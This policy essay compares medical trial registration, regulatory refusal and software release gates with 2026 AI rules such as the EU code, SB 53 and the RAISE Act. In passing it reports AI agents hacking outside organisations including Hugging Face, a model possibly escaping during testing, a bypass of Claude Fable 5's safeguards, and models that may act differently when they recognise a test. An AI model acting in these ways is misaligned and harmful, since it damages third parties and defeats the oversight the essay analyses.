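Registration makes it harder to change a trial's plan without anyone noticing. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and in 2005 the editors of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not registered before enrolling patients. The registry keeps dated copies of earlier entries, so anyone can see whether a sponsor changed the main outcome or the length of follow-up after the trial began. If a public entry for the celecoxib trial had listed up to 65 weeks of treatment, JAMA's reviewers could have asked why the paper covered only 26 weeks.

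Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 on 55 large trials of heart-disease treatments and supplements funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Such a drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously been choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. It may partly have other causes, such as better ordinary care, which leaves new treatments less room to help.

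A register does little if nobody checks it. The COMPare team found undeclared changes in most of the trials it examined, years after registration became normal. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that 41% of 4,209 trials had met this deadline, and that the FDA had not fined any sponsor for missing it.

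### An outside body that can refuse

A regulator that can reject an application can in principle stop every kind of erosion, because the company needs its approval regardless of how the evidence was weakened. In 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, in the United States. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, despite pressure from Merrell. Late in 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, which it had caused in thousands of children abroad but few in the United States.

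But regulators can loosen their own standards. In November 2020, ten of eleven outside advisers told the FDA that Biogen's one favourable trial could not serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. Seven months later, the FDA approved the drug because it removed a protein associated with Alzheimer's. The same agency had kept to its published two-month follow-up requirement for Covid vaccines in autumn 2020.

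Regulators face deadlines too. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data.

### Automatic gates

Software that controls a release can hold an update back from the next group of machines until a set time has passed and errors have stayed below a limit. Clare Liguori's *Automating safe, hands-off deployments* describes typical waits at Amazon of at least an hour after an update reaches a small first group, at least 12 hours after the first wave of regions, and two to four hours after each later wave. A team can also require a minimum number of uses, because a period of low traffic reveals few faults. Liguori's example is 100 requests, which would catch gross faults but few others.

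A gate makes a stage harder to skip because somebody has to override the gate. If Microsoft's release system had required a week in Release Preview, the company could still have published the October 2018 Update without it, but one identifiable person would have had to approve that. The evidence that gates work comes mainly from companies' own accounts. Cloudflare's gradual process limited the outage of February 2026, although an engineer had to stop the process by hand.

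Emergencies are the usual argument for allowing overrides of a test plan. Suppose attackers are infecting 500 of a company's ten million machines every hour, and an update would stop them. Waiting 12 hours to test the update would allow 6,000 more infections. But if one update in 1,000 crashes every machine, releasing it untested would cause an average of 10,000 crashes. A one-hour trial would catch most such faults and allow only 500 more infections. The plan should therefore probably include a short emergency test rather than an option to skip testing.

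The person who approves an override should not be responsible for the launch. Google's published sample policy for its software teams stops ordinary releases when a service has exceeded its permitted errors over four weeks. Urgent fixes can continue, and disagreements go to the chief technology officer. A company should also count its overrides, because a rule it waives every time protects nobody. NASA's managers waived the constraint on the shuttle's O-rings before every launch.

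### Blocking power for testers

OpenAI's expert testers could only advise against the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but giving every tester a veto could block many sound updates. If ten testers each wrongly and independently object to 5% of good updates, about 40% of good updates will draw at least one objection. A more practical rule would let any tester pause a release for a few days while someone tests for the suspected fault. A senior person outside the product team could then overrule the objection in writing.

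The formal power to withhold approval may not be enough if testers are afraid to use it. Some Boeing employees had this power when they certified parts of the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey of these employees, later released by a House committee, 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Legal protection can help people who object. California's AI safety law, SB 53, lets whistleblowers sue if their employer retaliates against them, according to the law firm Steptoe. But this protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so a programmer who notices a skipped test may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the protection. The European AI Office,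 which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has opened a whistleblower channel.

### The rules for AI developers in late 2026

Developers still write most of their own test plans, but some laws now make them publish and follow those plans. The table compares the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
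|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Published July 2025, EU enforcement powers from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Testing time | At least 20 business days for most tests, given as an example | No minimum | No minimum |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Developer describes its own approach | Developer describes its own approach |
| Changes to the framework | Dated log with reasons | Published with reasons within 30 days | Published with reasons within 30 days |
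| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

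The code requires companies to give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and suggests a minimum of 20 business days for most tests. The same standard applies to outside evaluators. METR had 15 days with o3 and ten working days with Mythos 5.1. A company could argue that a shorter period was adequate in a particular case, but it would have to defend departing from the published minimum. Evaluators should also get enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

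A company can do without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. To meet the second condition, the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick tests of the relevant abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk.

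This is a written rule for using old results in place of new ones, and it is stricter than the reasoning OpenAI gave for o1 because it requires fresh tests of the new model. But the developer applies the rule itself and may not know about a difference that should disqualify the model, just as CrowdStrike did not know about its missing 21st value.

If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the model's safety case, it must update its assessment before putting the changed version on the market. It can reuse earlier results that still apply. The code is weaker on changes to the plan itself, because it requires a company to settle its framework at least two weeks before release but sets no such notice period for later updates. OpenAI published its revised framework one day before it released o3.

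The code also divides responsibility inside the company. One way to comply is to put an executive who does not also run research or products in charge of monitoring risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats this part of the code as the one most in need of clarification and provides a checklist.

### How the EU enforces its rules

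*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The Commission can therefore block a model, but developers do not need its approval to launch one. They must normally send their report on a model by the time it goes on the market, but can sometimes send the full version up to 15 business days later.

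The Commission also has few people for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the EU lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that Brussels had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

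The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it doesn't, the Act leaves out the period when a developer knows least about its model.

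### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It applies in full to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not specify how long developers must test or what result permits release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

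The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules several times. The first allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, which OpenAI had rated high for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it was interpreting its own rule after seeing the test results.

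In May OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the company had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to the tests it had published under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project replied that those tests did not include an assessment of loss of control. California does not appear to have fined OpenAI over any of these allegations.

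The missing tiers are easy to spot because OpenAI had promised something specific. Breaches of a vague plan are harder to spot, so a law that punishes companies for breaking their own plans gives them a reason to write vague ones. Requiring the plans to include certain numbers, such as a minimum testing time, would reduce that temptation.

SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents, but it did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI itself urged California to go beyond reporting requirements (Fortune, 2026).

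New York's version has a similar gap. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident in its own right only if it causes death or injury. The act does more about internal deployment, requiring developers to explain how they review risks before using a model extensively themselves and, by default, to send the state a summary of their assessments of internal risk every three months. Legislators cut the largest fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million before the act took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

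### Federal testing before release

The US government has intervened in model releases without a published standard for doing so. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government barred non-citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after working with Anthropic on a system to block attempts to bypass the safeguards.

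That month it also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, starting with a small group of trusted partners to allow for safety evaluations, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The company said this should not become the long-term default and that it was working with the government on "a repeatable process". Anthropic asked for consistent standards.

These interventions show that the government can delay or interrupt a release. They were not a precommitted protocol, because neither company could have looked up beforehand which tests its model had to pass. Both sides could therefore bargain over the standard after seeing the results. The White House was reportedly preparing a more systematic approach involving the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government.

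### Why dependent evaluators are weakly placed

Without a legal right of access, a third-party evaluator depends on the developer, which decides whether to invite it, which snapshot it gets, how long it has, and sometimes what it can publish. An evaluator that protests about a short deadline may not get the next model, and few other companies have models of comparable importance to test. So it may accept a week of testing and describe the limits of its work politely. It can do this honestly, and some access is probably better than none.

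The Midas Project adds that AI companies also write the standards that others judge them by. Even a strict evaluator can therefore end up applying a lenient standard.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much auditors' reports depend on how they are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories then reduced their emissions. The researchers had an advantage that AI evaluators lack, because a second inspector could measure the same chimney against a fixed legal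 limit.

The EU code addresses part of the problem. It promises evaluators adequate time and control over publishing their findings, and it forbids retaliation against those who test models already on the market. But developers still select the evaluators. A regulator could assign them instead and pay them from a levy on the industry. Such a levy would have a precedent in New York, which will charge large developers for the cost of administering the RAISE Act.

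*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, calls for a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. Because companies hold much of the expertise and early rules could entrench bad methods, the report supports giving them flexibility, but only if government can verify their claims.

### Which medical designs carry over

Registration would be the easiest design to adopt. Before testing a model, a developer could file a dated plan that names the tests, the minimum time for each and the results that would block release. Details that might help attackers could go to a regulator in confidence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only a general framework in advance. The report on a particular model can appear on the day of release, so a reader who learns that testers had one week can't tell whether the developer had planned on four.

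Hiding interim results is harder in AI development than in drug trials, because developers use test results to improve the model, whereas a drug usually stays the same throughout a trial. Developers could still have an outside group run a private set of tests on the nearly finished model and report to a committee with no responsibility for the launch. Each set would be most informative the first time it is run, because a developer that then trains on the failures may raise the score without fixing the underlying problem.

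When a company changes how it makes a biological drug, regulators expect it to compare the old and new versions in the laboratory, and to run further studies if doubts remain. An AI developer could similarly run a fixed set of short tests on every new snapshot and repeat the full tests if any score moved by more than a stated amount. But chemists know much more about which differences matter between two batches of a drug than anyone knows about which differences matter between two versions of a model.

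Stopping boundaries transfer least well from clinical trials to AI evaluation because they need an agreed main outcome, such as deaths within 28 days. In comments on an OpenAI policy proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the field still lacks agreed methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of loss of control and a system of certified assessors.

A boundary can still work for a narrow question. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model steals login credentials in fewer than 1 in 1,000 long tasks. By the rule of three, the developer needs 3,000 tasks without a theft. If each task takes eight hours and 500 can run at once, the test takes two days. The plan could require the count to restart whenever a theft leads to more training, and each restart would add only another two days. The result would hold only for tasks like those in the test,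 and only if the model did not behave differently because it recognised the test.

Software is a better precedent than medicine for what happens after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can widen access in stages and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it can't take them back, so all the checks have to happen before release.

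### When the plan is out of date or too slow

A fixed test plan can quickly become useless in AI. A company that had promised in 2023 to run the same hacking puzzles on every model would now learn almost nothing from them. Delay can also do harm, as it did during the pandemic and does when a security update is waiting. These are good reasons to allow changes, but a plan can state in advance who may change it, on what evidence and with what public notice.

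The rules for changing a test plan should depend on whether the change adds or removes testing. An AI developer could add tests whenever it liked, just as clinical investigators can remove an immediate hazard without waiting for approval. To remove or shorten a test, it would need approval from someone outside the launch team and would have to publish its reasons before release. Except in an emergency, the looser rule would apply only to models whose testing had not yet begun, so nobody could tailor it to a particular set of results.

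Most current rules require less. The RAISE Act gives a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework and its justification, so on its face the act would allow a company to loosen its plan and release a model before explaining the change. OpenAI's 2025 clause on competitors at least sets conditions in advance, but OpenAI decides whether they have been met.
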